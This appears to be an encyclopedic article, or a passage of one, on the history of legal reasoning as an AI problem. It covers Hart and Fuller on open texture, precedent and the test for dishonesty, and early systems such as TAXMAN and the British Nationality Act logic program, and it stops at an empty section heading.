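# Legal reasoning as an AI research problem: from rule-based expert systems to neural legal question answering

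## What legal reasoning demands of a program

Legal reasoning means working out what the law requires in a particular situation and giving reasons that a court could accept. Lawyers do this when advising clients, as do judges when deciding disputes. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to make computers do parts of this work, at first by writing legal rules as logic and most recently by putting questions to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. These attempts bear on an older dispute among lawyers about how much of a legal decision follows from rules and what the decision-maker relies on for the rest.

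Most legal rules come from statutes or case law. Statutes are written laws that legislatures enact in general terms. Case law is the body of rules that lawyers draw out of earlier court decisions. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared the two to ways of teaching a child manners. A father may tell his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, or he may take off his own hat at the door and tell the boy to watch. Hart observed that the spoken rule seems to leave less to guesswork, since the boy who only watches must work out whether it matters which hand his father used or where the hat went afterwards.

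### Applying a statute

England's *Theft Act 1968* opens by defining theft in one sentence with five conditions. The person must appropriate something, that is, treat it as an owner would. The thing must be property and must belong to somebody else. The person must act dishonestly and must intend to deprive the other of the thing permanently. Suppose Ann takes a neighbour's bicycle and sells it. Selling is an owner's act, a bicycle is property, the neighbour owned it, Ann did not mean to return it, and nobody would call her conduct honest. All five conditions hold, so Ann is guilty of theft. A computer can easily draw that conclusion once somebody has supplied the five facts.

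The next five sections qualify almost every word. Ann does not act dishonestly if she believes that the neighbour would have consented had he known. Borrowing is not ordinarily theft, but it becomes theft when its length and circumstances make it equivalent to an outright taking. Picking wild mushrooms on another person's land is not theft unless the picker does it for sale or reward. Wild creatures count as property, but nobody can steal an untamed one that is not ordinarily kept in captivity unless another person already possesses it or is in the course of taking possession of it.

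A programmer can write down exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, but the word "dishonestly" is harder to encode. Parliament listed three beliefs that rule dishonesty out and added that a person willing to pay may still be dishonest. It did not define the word any further. For anyone the list doesn't cover, English lawyers look for the word's meaning in decided cases.

### Precedent

A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow or must distinguish. A court creates one when it settles a disagreement about the law, which most lawsuits don't involve because the parties disagree only about what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical judgment contains the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on that issue, and the result, meaning which side won. In common-law countries such as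 England and the United States, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it, even when they think it wrong. Lawyers call the binding part the *ratio decidendi* and the judges' other remarks, which later courts need not follow, *obiter dicta*. Some other legal systems let lawyers cite earlier cases but require the court to base its decision on legislation or other material.

Judges rarely state the binding part of a decision as an explicit rule, so later lawyers have to extract it, and they can state it more or less broadly. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the House of Lords held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though they had no contract. Lawyers could read that ruling as covering only beverages, everything people consume, or any article for human use.

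A later court may also distinguish a precedent, that is, decline to follow it because the facts differ in some way. Suppose a court ordered the recipient of a gift to return it because the giver was a trustee who held the property for someone else and had no right to give it away. If the recipient in a later case has used the property as security for a loan, the court may rule that recipients who have relied on a gift in this way can keep it. Its narrower rule must keep every condition of the old one and still give the same result in the earlier case, but it can add a condition that nobody had written down before.

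English courts have changed the meaning of "dishonestly" while the statutory definition of theft has stayed the same. Under *R v Ghosh* (1982), which criminal courts followed for 35 years, a defendant was dishonest if the conduct was dishonest by the standards of reasonable and honest people and the defendant realised that it was (2 Bedford Row, 2020). The Supreme Court dropped the second requirement in 2017, in the case of a professional gambler whom a casino had refused to pay £7.7 million on the ground that he had cheated. Under the new test, set out in Maitland Chambers' *Ivey v Genting Casinos (T/A Crockfords Club) (2017)*, a court finds out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts and then judges the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Defendants can therefore no longer defend themselves by showing that they sincerely failed to see that others would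 think the conduct dishonest.

The gambler's case was a civil one, so the justices' remarks on criminal law were *obiter*, and under the ordinary doctrine of precedent *Ghosh* still bound the criminal courts. The Court of Appeal (2020) nevertheless adopted the new test in *R v Barton and Booth*. According to the Law Gazette's *R v Barton and another* (2020), the court reasoned that lower courts must comply when the Supreme Court directs them to abandon a binding decision and replaces it with another test. A program that applied the ordinary doctrine without error would have wrongly concluded that *Ghosh* still governed.

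### Open texture: vehicles in the park

Ordinary words, like grand moral ones, can be hard to apply. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a motor car, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. A real case probably inspired the example. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces it to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

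Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded", he wrote. Someone must decide whether a roller skate, for example, is a vehicle before deduction can begin. Hart did not conclude that such decisions are arbitrary, since one may be better than another for reasons other than its logical relation to premises.

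In 1961 Hart called this feature of rules their open texture, meaning that no definition settles in advance, for every case, whether a term applies. He took the phrase from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, but Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men meant different things by it. Waismann meant that words that are precise today could become vague tomorrow, as "gold" might if a metal turned up with all the properties of gold and a new kind of radiation. Hart's roller skates are an ordinary borderline case that already exists. A programmer has to provide for known borderline cases but cannot provide for those that nobody has imagined.

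Longer definitions do not solve the problem. Rules for interpreting rules also consist of general words, so they need interpreting too. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. A lawmaker who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has chosen peace over motor cars, but has not chosen between peace and a child's electric toy car until the case arises. A rigid definition would settle the toy car case in advance, but only, in Hart's phrase, "in the dark". Sometimes the law leaves the choice open on purpose, as when it requires people to take "reasonable" care and lets courts decide afterwards what that meant.

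The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller attacked the part of this account that Hart had thought safest. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) asks about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount in the park as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but it is far from obvious that the rule keeps it out. Fuller thought an ordinary car was an easy case because, whether the rule exists to preserve quiet or to protect people out walking, a noisy car would defeat either purpose. He also considered a rule against sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train dozes off sitting upright. Another man has lain down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller plainly believed that a judge could fine the other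 man, release the passenger, and remain faithful to the law.

As Schauer explains, Fuller largely accepted the idea of a penumbra but denied that language alone ever fixes a core. If Hart was right, a program that matches words to their standard instances will handle most cases correctly and need help only at the edges. But if Fuller was right, it may also fail on a truck that fits the word "vehicle" exactly, unless it has some representation of what the rule is for.

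In *The Missing Link Revisited*, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon sketched such a representation for the park. He supposed that a city wants its parks to promote relaxation, exercise and civic pride, and considered how each object affects those aims. An ambulance may enter in an emergency, because keeping it out would endanger the park's users. A memorial tank doesn't move, so it does none of the harm that moving vehicles do. The answer for roller skates depends on whether the city ranks exercise above relaxation. The method gives a reason in every case, but somebody still has to rank the aims.

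### Easy and hard questions

A legal question is easy if competent lawyers would agree on the answer and hard if they could seriously argue either way. The same ban on vehicles in a park raises an easy question about a bus and a hard one about a toy car. Hart identified plain cases by general agreement that the word applies. On this view, difficulty depends partly on the people who use the law, so a program cannot determine it from the rule's text alone.

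Courts see a disproportionate share of hard cases, because people seldom pay to litigate when nobody doubts the outcome. Hart had aimed his example at the legal realists, American jurists who stressed how little rules determine decisions, and he suspected them of looking too much at disputed appeals. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, had already conceded in 1930 that litigated cases bear the same relation to the underlying mass of disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". A program that learns from decided cases therefore learns from a skewed sample.

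Sorting easy legal questions from hard ones itself takes legal judgment. Bench-Capon and Visser recount in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* that builders of practical systems often confined them to easy questions, then had trouble deciding which questions were easy. Anne Gardner's 1980s program for contract questions used a computational test to identify the hard ones.

### Why law attracted AI researchers, and why it resisted them

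Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist who helped found the field of AI and law, surveyed it in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1988). According to Rissland, law appealed to AI researchers partly because so much legal knowledge already exists in writing, in statutes, reported decisions and textbooks that publishers have carefully indexed. Lawyers also habitually examine their own reasoning. Judges publish their reasons and scholars analyze them, so researchers can study how people reached a decision as well as what they decided.

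Rissland also described what makes the field difficult. Rules have exceptions that their drafters do not always write down, as the ambulance in the park shows. Sources also conflict. Bench-Capon discusses three old wild-animal cases that American law teachers use. In *Pierson v Post* a man hunting a fox with hounds on open land lost to a man who killed the fox and carried it off. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* a pond owner who lured and shot ducks for a living won against a man who maliciously frightened them away with guns. In *Young v Hitchens* a fisherman had almost closed his net when a rival slipped through the gap and took the fish. The earlier cases conflict here because the fisherman, like the fox hunter, had not yet caught the animals but, like the pond owner, was earning his living.

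Bench-Capon showed that the outcomes of the fox and duck cases are logically consistent with a win for either fisherman. The purposes the judges gave settle which one should win. In the fox case they wanted a clear rule that would prevent quarrels, and in the duck case they wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets. The rival would have brought the same fish to the same markets, so encouraging trade favors neither fisherman. The need for a clear rule favors the rival, who did win.

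Rissland's last two difficulties are that legal answers change over time, as the test for dishonesty did, and that whoever decides a legal question must justify the decision. A judge who named the right winner but gave no reasons would have done only part of the job.

### Hand-written rules and learned patterns

A symbolic program works on explicit statements that people have written, such as the five conditions of theft, and combines them by fixed rules of logic. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies hand-written rules to facts a user supplies. Its author can point to the rule behind each conclusion and correct that rule if it is wrong. Expert systems handle open-textured words poorly. As Bench-Capon and Visser describe the usual design, the program in effect asks the user whether the taker acted dishonestly and reasons from the reply, which leaves the hardest part to the user.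 Programs that compare a new case with precedents are also symbolic if people have described the precedents by hand, feature by feature.

Other programs learn from examples, without anyone writing rules for them. The programmer supplies many past cases, each converted to numbers and paired with its result, and the program adjusts a mathematical formula until it reproduces the results as well as it can. A neural network is a formula of this kind with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the program compares the network's output with the correct one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over the whole collection of cases. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict the next piece of text, and it answers a question by continuing the text of the question. It does not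 need to ask the user whether Ann was dishonest, because it can produce an answer from patterns in what people have written. But nobody can inspect the network and find the rule from which the answer followed.

### Predicting, answering and justifying

Researchers have set programs three different tasks, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another. One is predicting which side will win a case. Predictions are checked against the court's decision, and anything that correlates with that decision helps, including the identity of the judge, which no lawyer could offer as a reason.

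Answering a legal question means stating what the law requires on given facts. The answer is correct if it matches the law, which a court may get wrong. A hard question may have no single correct answer. Justifying an answer means citing the rule or precedent that supports it and showing that this authority exists, is still in force, covers the facts and leads to the conclusion.

A program can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose that Ann picks wild mushrooms in a farmer's wood for her own supper, and a program concludes that she has not stolen them because wild mushrooms are not property. The conclusion is correct, but the reason is false. Ann has committed no theft because she did not pick the mushrooms for sale or reward. By the same false reasoning, the program would wrongly conclude that a man who picked mushrooms to sell to a restaurant had not stolen them. Testing the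 program on fifty people picking their own supper would not have revealed the error.

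## From logic for drafting to the first programs, 1957–1981

### Symbolic logic as a drafting tool

The earliest proposal was a drafting method that involved no computer. Layman Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, traced much of the litigation over statutes, contracts and wills to drafters who had left it unclear how the parts of a sentence fit together. Allen, then a research fellow at Yale Law School, wanted drafters to borrow a few connecting words from logic, each with one fixed meaning, and to put every condition on its own numbered line. He called the method "systematic pulverization" and designed it for readers with no training in mathematics.

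One of Allen's examples is an English will that reached the House of Lords in 1944. The testator had left money to "charitable or benevolent" objects that his executors would choose. English law let a testator leave that choice to executors only if every possible recipient was a charity, so the gift's validity depended on the meaning of "or". Under Allen's method, the drafter would have had to choose among five symbols. The symbol "&" means that an object must be both charitable and benevolent. A double line makes the two words equivalent, as in "charitable, that is to say benevolent". "&OR" covers objects that are either or both, while "OR" covers objects that are one but not the other. A lower-case "or" marks the ambiguity as deliberate.

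With "&" or the double line, all the money goes to charity and the will stands. With "&OR" or "OR", the executors could pick a benevolent object that is not a charity, and the will fails. Most of the Lords read "or" as offering alternatives and held the will invalid. A judge in the court below was sure the testator would have cut "benevolent" if anyone had warned him that the money would otherwise go to cousins he had probably never heard of.

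The word "if" causes similar trouble. Section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model statute, let a seller cancel a sale when the goods were still undelivered, the buyer had defaulted and the seller gave notice. A seller who meets all three conditions may cancel, but the sentence does not settle whether a seller who misses one may also cancel. Courts had interpreted such wording both ways. Allen noted that a drafter can make each condition indispensable or allow cancellation without it, so a sentence with three conditions has eight possible readings. He wrote out all eight and, after comparing other sections of the act, preferred the one in which the conditions are sufficient but none is indispensable.

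The method also exposed gaps. Jerome Hall, a leading scholar of criminal law, had drafted a new rule on insanity. One part stated when a mentally ill person commits no crime, and another listed what the jury should decide about the defendant's capacity to understand. Once Allen had set out both parts line by line, he found nothing that connected the jury's findings to the verdict.

Allen's symbols fix how conditions combine but don't resolve the open texture of each condition, such as the meaning of "benevolent". He accepted that many statutes need general words and that judges must fill the gaps these leave. He wanted to remove only the gaps that careless drafting creates.

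In 1949 the American lawyer Lee Loevinger had called for something far more ambitious, a science of law that he named jurimetrics, and had compared traditional jurisprudence to astrology. Philip Greenspun's *Computer-Aided Law?* quotes the comparison and lists Allen's logic among the schemes for replacing traditional jurisprudence altogether, which overstates what Allen asked for. A generation later, *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting* (Allen and Engholm, 1980) still recommended elementary logic to drafters. Researchers at Imperial College London went on to use logic programs to find conflicts and ambiguities in draft statutes.

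### Two designs on paper

In 1970 the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the lawyer Thomas Headrick discussed programs for practicing lawyers that would give advice, analyze a legal position and construct arguments, as Rissland, Ashley and Loui recount in *AI and Law*. Buchanan had worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He and Headrick had goal-directed rules in mind. A program using such rules starts from the conclusion to be established, finds a rule that would yield it, and takes that rule's conditions as its next goals, continuing until it reaches facts it can check. To show that Ann stole the bicycle, it would start from "theft" and work back through the five conditions.

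Buchanan and Headrick also stressed reasoning by analogy, long before programs could do it. A lawyer working backwards stops at a condition that no further rule defines, and then looks for a decided case with similar facts. An example is the question of whether the fisherman in *Young v Hitchens* possessed the fish.

Jeffrey Meldman's doctoral dissertation at MIT (1975) described a program, which he never implemented, for analyzing two legal claims, assault and battery. In Greenspun's account, the user would enter the facts as short formal statements. If Joe punches Fred on the shoulder, the user records a hit, with Joe as its agent, a fist as its instrument and a shoulder as its destination, and adds that the fist is part of Joe and the shoulder part of Fred. The stored definition of battery requires a contact with the plaintiff, an act of the defendant that caused it, and intent. Because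 the user has recorded a hit rather than a contact, Meldman arranged concepts in a hierarchy in which a hit is a kind of contact, so that the program could match the two. When a fact matched nothing, the program would question the user until it found a match or ran out of questions, and then give a conclusion with its justification.

Thorne McCarty, a law professor at Buffalo, thought such cases were a poor place to begin. Law students find them simple because they already know how people get hurt, on purpose or by accident, with or without justification. McCarty (1980) pointed out in *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant* that a program has none of that knowledge. If Joe had grabbed Fred's shoulder to pull him out of the path of a car, the contact, the act and the intent to touch him would all still be present, but only someone who knows about cars and rescues would see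 why Fred should not win.

### TAXMAN

McCarty chose to work on corporate tax law, one of the most artificial areas of law. The law gives people rights over physical things, treats those rights as things that people can own and trade, and then builds further rights on top of them. Corporate tax law deals with rights near the top of this structure. Lawyers find it difficult, but a program can represent its companies, shares and dividends without representing much of ordinary life.

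McCarty described his first program, TAXMAN, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977. It dealt with corporate reorganisations, in which companies exchange shares for other shares or for assets. Shareholders can postpone tax on such an exchange if it fits one of the definitions in the tax code. He and the computer scientist N. S. Sridharan published the notation of its successor, TAXMAN II, in *Proceedings of the Third Biennial Conference* (1980), the papers of a Canadian meeting on artificial intelligence.

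TAXMAN II stores the facts as a network in which each item fills in a template with labelled slots. The ownership template has slots for the owner, who must be a person or a corporation, and the property. The stock template has slots for the issuing corporation, the number of shares, their total face value, whether they carry votes, and whether they are common or preferred. In one example, a New Jersey corporation has issued 294,271 voting common shares and 160,686 non-voting preferred shares, and a man named Phellis owns 250 of the common shares.

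Transactions change the network from one state to the next. The rule for a transfer requires that one party own a property in the earlier state and another party own it in the later state. Selling part of a holding takes more steps. If Phellis sold 100 of his 250 shares, the program would split the holding into lots of 100 and 150, check that the lots add up to 250, change the owner of the first lot, and merge it with any shares the buyer already had.

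Legal concepts are patterns that the program searches for in the network, and larger patterns consist of smaller ones. An exchange is a pair of transfers, an acquisition is a sequence of exchanges, and control is ownership of a certain percentage of a corporation's stock. Under the tax code, a "B" reorganisation occurs when one corporation acquires another's stock solely in exchange for its own voting stock and controls the other immediately afterwards. In TAXMAN II's pattern, the property the first corporation acquires must be shares in the second, the property it gives must be its own voting shares, and it must control the second at the end.

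If Alpha gives some of its voting shares for nine-tenths of Beta's stock, the program expands "acquisition" and "control" into specific facts about who owned what before and after the deal, finds them all in the network, and classifies the deal as a B reorganisation. If Alpha pays partly in cash, the cash does not match "voting shares in Alpha", and the classification fails. The checking procedure can also return "unknown", with the part of the condition it could not settle.

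### Why plain rules could not define income

The original TAXMAN could classify reorganisations because Congress had defined them by lists of conditions. McCarty and Sridharan nevertheless called the program "seriously deficient" as a model of legal reasoning, because lawyers also argue about concepts that have no such definition. McCarty's main example was the concept of income in *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920).

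Myrtle Macomber owned 2,200 shares in Standard Oil of California when the company gave shareholders one new share for every two they held. Congress had taxed such stock dividends as income, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether they were income under the Sixteenth Amendment, which permits a federal income tax. The Court held, five to four, that they were not. The decision dominated the front page of the *New York Times* (Kornhauser, 2017, *The Story of Eisner v. Macomber*), and it still shapes the rule that a gain must be "realized" before the government taxes it.

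TAXMAN could have recorded every relevant fact. Macomber's 2,200 shares became 3,300, and the company's total number of shares also grew by half, so her fraction of the company stayed the same. But the program would also have needed a template for income. The government would win if that template covered stock dividends and lose if it didn't, so the programmer would have had to settle the dispute before the program ran. The statutes gave little help in defining income. An earlier tax act, discussed in the Court's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), taxed "gains or profits and income derived from any source whatever", which partly explains income by using the word "income".

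The justices argued by comparison. According to David Gordon's summary of *Eisner v. Macomber 252 U.S. 189 (1920)*, Justice Pitney held that the dividend merely readjusted the evidence of an interest the shareholder already owned. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, replied that the tax should follow the substance of a transaction and that the dividend was profit.

In McCarty's later theory, such comparisons are part of the concept itself. An open-textured concept consists of a prototype, which is a fairly concrete example described in the same terms as the facts, and a sequence of deformations, which change one concrete example into another. One side can use a cash dividend as a prototype of income. If the shareholder immediately spends the cash on new shares in the same company, she ends up in Macomber's position, which makes the stock dividend look like income. The other side can use a company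 that keeps its profits, so that its shares gain value and nobody owes tax yet. If that company also hands out extra certificates, its shareholders end up in Macomber's position too, and the stock dividend does not look like income. Lawyers on each side argue that their own prototype is the closer one.

The concept went on changing after 1920. The Phellis in the program's example was a real shareholder in the du Pont company of New Jersey, which had transferred its business to a new Delaware corporation. The new corporation's shares went to the old company's shareholders, and in 1921 the Court held that those Phellis received were income. A programmer who had written "stock dividends are not income" in 1920 would have had to revise the rule a year later. In a 1943 opinion, the Court distinguished Macomber's dividend from those that gave shareholders a different stock or a different proportionate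 interest. McCarty and Sridharan argued that prototypes and deformations explain how a legal concept can change in this way and still remain stable enough to use.

In 1980, only the templates worked. McCarty did not fully implement the theory for more than a decade, because the programming languages of the time were not expressive enough and he had not precisely defined what a prototype was. His eventual program reconstructed the arguments of both Pitney and Brandeis, but that is different from choosing between them, and the Court itself had split five to four.

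### Settling product liability claims

Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how lawyers and insurance adjusters decide what a claim for injury from a defective product is worth. *Rule-Based Models of Legal Expertise* (Waterman and Peterson, 1980) describes their expert system, LDS, as embodying the knowledge of a specialist in product liability law. They used it to study how changes in legal doctrine affect settlements. An analyst could change the rule for one doctrine, run the same claim again and compare the results.

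They wrote it in ROSIE, a RAND language in which every rule has the form "IF (conditions) THEN (actions)". Waterman, Anderson and colleagues (1979) explained in *Design of A Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise* that the computer carries out the actions when facts that match the conditions appear in its database. In *Models of Legal Decisionmaking* (1981), Waterman and Peterson turned what professionals told them about each stage of bargaining into rules that together determine how the parties reach a settlement.

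Unlike TAXMAN's rules, which follow the tax code's definition of a B reorganisation, an adjuster's rule of thumb is correct only if people in the trade behave that way. A program that reproduced adjusters' habits could predict settlements accurately even where the adjusters were wrong about the law.

Waterman and Peterson had difficulty with the open texture of legal terms and with modelling negation and exceptions. Rissland and colleagues record the same difficulties in the later work at Imperial College. If a rule applies when "the manufacturer gave no warning", a program cannot apply it just because its database contains no warning, since the user may not have mentioned one. Exceptions add conditions to every rule they qualify.

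Insurers and law firms were slow to adopt such tools. In *New Tools for Reducing Civil Litigation Expenses*, Peterson (1983) described four computer methods for valuing civil claims, including modelling with rules, and reported that most were not widely used.

### What the projects had shown by 1981

TAXMAN had shown that a program could carry out fairly complex legal deductions when the law itself had created the objects involved. McCarty concluded that an expert system for corporate tax was feasible. He did not expect the same for most other areas of law, because their facts and concepts were harder to represent than those in the successful scientific and medical programs. DENDRAL could represent any molecule as a simple diagram. MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, could describe a patient by which symptoms were present or absent and by laboratory test results. Legal facts, however, include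 what people believed and intended, and lawyers often change the boundaries of the most important legal concepts as they apply them.

The programs were also still small. Hustler (1982) reported in *Programming Law in Logic* that a system written in AIMDS, the language of TAXMAN II, had apparently not reached practical large-scale use.

All these designs also relied on a person to translate the story into the program's vocabulary, and that translation can decide a case. A user of Meldman's system who recorded that Joe "hit" Fred would have supplied the contact that battery requires. If Fred said that Joe hit him and Joe said that Fred walked into his arm, the program could not choose between the two descriptions.

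## Statutes written as computer rules, from 1983 to the present

### The British Nationality Act program

A group at Imperial College London started from the wording of a statute, whereas TAXMAN's designers had to invent a vocabulary of shares and transfers before they could write down a tax rule. In July and August 1983 a student in the group, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without a lawyer's help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues explained in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) that the Act suited the experiment because it was largely self-contained and so new that no court had yet interpreted it.

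They used Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a set of if-then rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Such a program is called a logic program. The computer runs it by the backward search that Buchanan and Headrick had described in 1970, and questions the user when it has no rule or stored fact to use.

Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom a British citizen if the birth took place on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force, and if at that time the mother or father was a citizen or was settled in the country. In a simplified notation, the rule looks like this:

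```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, section 1.1) if
    born_in_UK(X) and
    birth_date(X, Date) and
    on_or_after(Date, 1 January 1983) and
    has_qualifying_parent(X, Date)
```

X stands for any person and Date for any date. Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for parents who were citizens on that date and one for parents who were settled. Another two state that a mother is a parent and a father is a parent, which drafters would leave unstated.

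Sadri's first version concluded only that X "is a British citizen". But section 1(3) lets certain people register as citizens if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2), so the program had to record under which subsection and on what date each person acquired citizenship. It then needed another rule to connect acquiring citizenship with having it. Under that rule, a person is a citizen on a given day if he is alive, acquired citizenship on or before that day, and has not since renounced or lost it.

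Of the later sections, section 48, which covers children whose parent died before they were born, took only a few extra rules, but sections 47 and 50 forced larger changes. Section 50 counted a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 let a child become legitimate when the parents later married. Parenthood could therefore begin on a date after the child's birth, so every rule that mentioned a parent had to change. Once the program had hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that how easy it was to make a change depended mostly on whether someone had happened to choose a convenient concept early on.

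They admitted that programmers regard such trial and error as bad practice, but saw no alternative. A mathematician can prove theorems from axioms but cannot prove in the same way that the axioms are the right ones. Similarly, the computer could derive the consequences of Sadri's rules, but only a person reading the Act could judge whether the rules matched it.

### Is Peter a British citizen?

In the published example, a user asks whether a boy called Peter is a British citizen on 16 January 1984 under any section of the Act. The program starts from the rule about having citizenship and turns its conditions into questions. Peter is alive and was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, so the answer now depends on his parents.

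When the program asks who Peter's father is, the user may type "why" instead of answering, and the program prints the chain of rules that led to the question. The father is William, born in 1952. William was born too early for section 1(1), so the program tries section 11, which made many existing citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies British citizens on 1 January 1983. The user confirms that William was such a citizen the day before and had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. Peter has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship, and the program concludes that he is a British citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", the program lists the rules and facts it relied on, so a lawyer who disagrees can find the faulty step.

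Most of these questions concern plain facts, such as dates and places, but William's right of abode is a legal question under another statute, the 1971 Act. The program simply accepts the user's answer. Sergot and colleagues suggested that an expert, or a second program containing that Act, could supply the answer.

The full translation had about 500 rules, but the computers available in 1983 could run only about 150 of them, enough to cover the acquisition of citizenship. The group tested the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people and never meant to put it into service.

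### The abandoned infant

Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or was settled there. This applies even if nobody has found the parents, unless someone shows otherwise.

Prolog usually handles "not" through negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. A traveller does the same when concluding that no train leaves at three because the timetable lists none. The method is sound only if the list is complete, a condition logicians call the closed world assumption. It works well for exceptions such as section 11(2), which excludes some people from the citizenship that section 11(1) confers. If the program cannot prove that William belongs to the excluded group, it treats him as not excluded.

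For the abandoned infant, Sadri's first rule contained a double negative. The baby was a citizen if the program could not prove that she was *not* born to a qualifying parent, with a similar condition about the place and date of birth. Suppose that nobody knows who the parents are, and that both negatives work by failure:

1. The program tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It has no information about any parent, so it fails.
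2. By negation as failure, it now accepts that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The rule gives her citizenship only if the program cannot prove that very statement. It has just proved it, so the condition fails.
4. The program does not find that she is a citizen.

The Act requires the opposite result. The program has treated a lack of information about the parents as evidence against them. "Unless the contrary is shown" does refer to a failure of proof, but "the contrary" is the factual claim that the baby's actual parents were neither citizens nor settled, and only evidence can establish it. Reading both negatives in the ordinary way would not help either, because they would cancel out and somebody would have to prove that the baby had a qualifying parent, a burden that section 1(2) removes.

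Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule by writing explicit conditions for proving the contrary. To show that a baby was not born to a qualifying parent, the program must now identify both parents and establish that neither qualified. If either parent is unknown, the proof fails and the baby is a citizen. The repair was incomplete, because establishing that a known parent was *not* a citizen would mean ruling out every route to citizenship in the Act. There were too many routes to write out, so the program asks the user.

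The exercise also exposed a gap in the statute. If the parents turn up years later and neither had qualified, the reason for treating the child as a citizen disappears. The drafters seem not to have foreseen this, since the Act had no provision for withdrawing the citizenship.

### Dead parents and good character

Some clauses depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. One covers a person who became a citizen by descent "or would have done so but for his having died". Philosophers have long struggled to say what makes such statements true, because it is unclear what else would have been different if the person had lived. The group decided that the drafters had used the phrase only to avoid repeating a long list of conditions. Sadri wrote the list out again for people who had died before the Act took effect but had otherwise met the requirements, which was tedious and added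 many rules.

A clause giving the Secretary of State discretion was easier to encode. It needed two rules, one for the ordinary case and one with the added condition that the Secretary of State had decided to apply the clause.

The Act also has open-textured conditions that it does not define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The group chose the simplest approach, assuming that the condition holds and attaching it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This makes the assumption explicit but does not help an applicant whose only doubt is whether he is of good character. Sergot and colleagues considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but left them out. They wrote that they had "not addressed the broad and much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". Their aim was to apply rules mechanically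 to individual cases.

COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a 2022 assessment from a European research project on computational law, accepts that disclaimer but raises a problem with letting users interpret vague terms. Only courts and tribunals can settle with authority what such a term means, yet a conclusion based on a user's own reading looks as firm as one based on a date of birth.

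### A larger and messier statute

The nationality statute was short and unusually well written, so the Imperial group next chose more typical legislation, the rules for supplementary benefit, Britain's payment of last resort for people whose other income fell short of their needs. These rules filled about 600 pages, a fifth of which dealt with entitlement. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, reported in 1987 that two people with no previous experience had encoded an estimated 90 per cent of the relevant law in about two months, in some 450 clauses. The researchers called such statistics "largely meaningless", because the quick work had skipped difficult points and nobody with legal training had checked it.

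Cross-references were the main problem. One regulation stated that a claimant is in full-time work only if he works at least 35 hours a week, subject to paragraph (2). Paragraph (2) excepted some self-employed people who were "working within the meaning of" the first paragraph. Read literally, the definition and the exception depend on each other, so a program that follows both never stops. When the group used logic to remove the circularity, they found that nobody could ever satisfy the exception. The drafters must have meant the 35-hour condition alone. But the same phrase later seemed to mean the whole definition, so the program needed two versions of it. A standard check can find such a loop, but someone still has to decide what the drafters meant.

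Time also caused problems. An official may decide in March that John was not entitled to benefit in January, and a tribunal may decide in June that he was. A program has to record when John became entitled separately from when anyone knew it. Two hospital stays less than a month apart could also count as one under special rules on continuity.

The clerks who paid the benefit worked from an official handbook, the S-Manual, which was about as long as the legislation itself. To apply the open-textured phrase "severely disabled person", a clerk following the manual in practice only had to check the files to see whether the person received certain other payments. Bench-Capon and colleagues pointed out that officials amended the manual separately from the legislation, so nothing guaranteed that the two agreed. They also described a program that would compare a clerk's assessment with the rules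 and report disagreements for the clerk to resolve.

Every such project must choose between following the text and following its logic. The group had wanted rules that resembled the sections they came from, because such rules are easier to check and to update when Parliament changes a section. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, noted that logical correctness can appear to conflict with other requirements of a good encoding. The full-time work rule is an example, because the version that follows the text loops, and making it run means departing from the text.

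### Susskind's case for deductive systems

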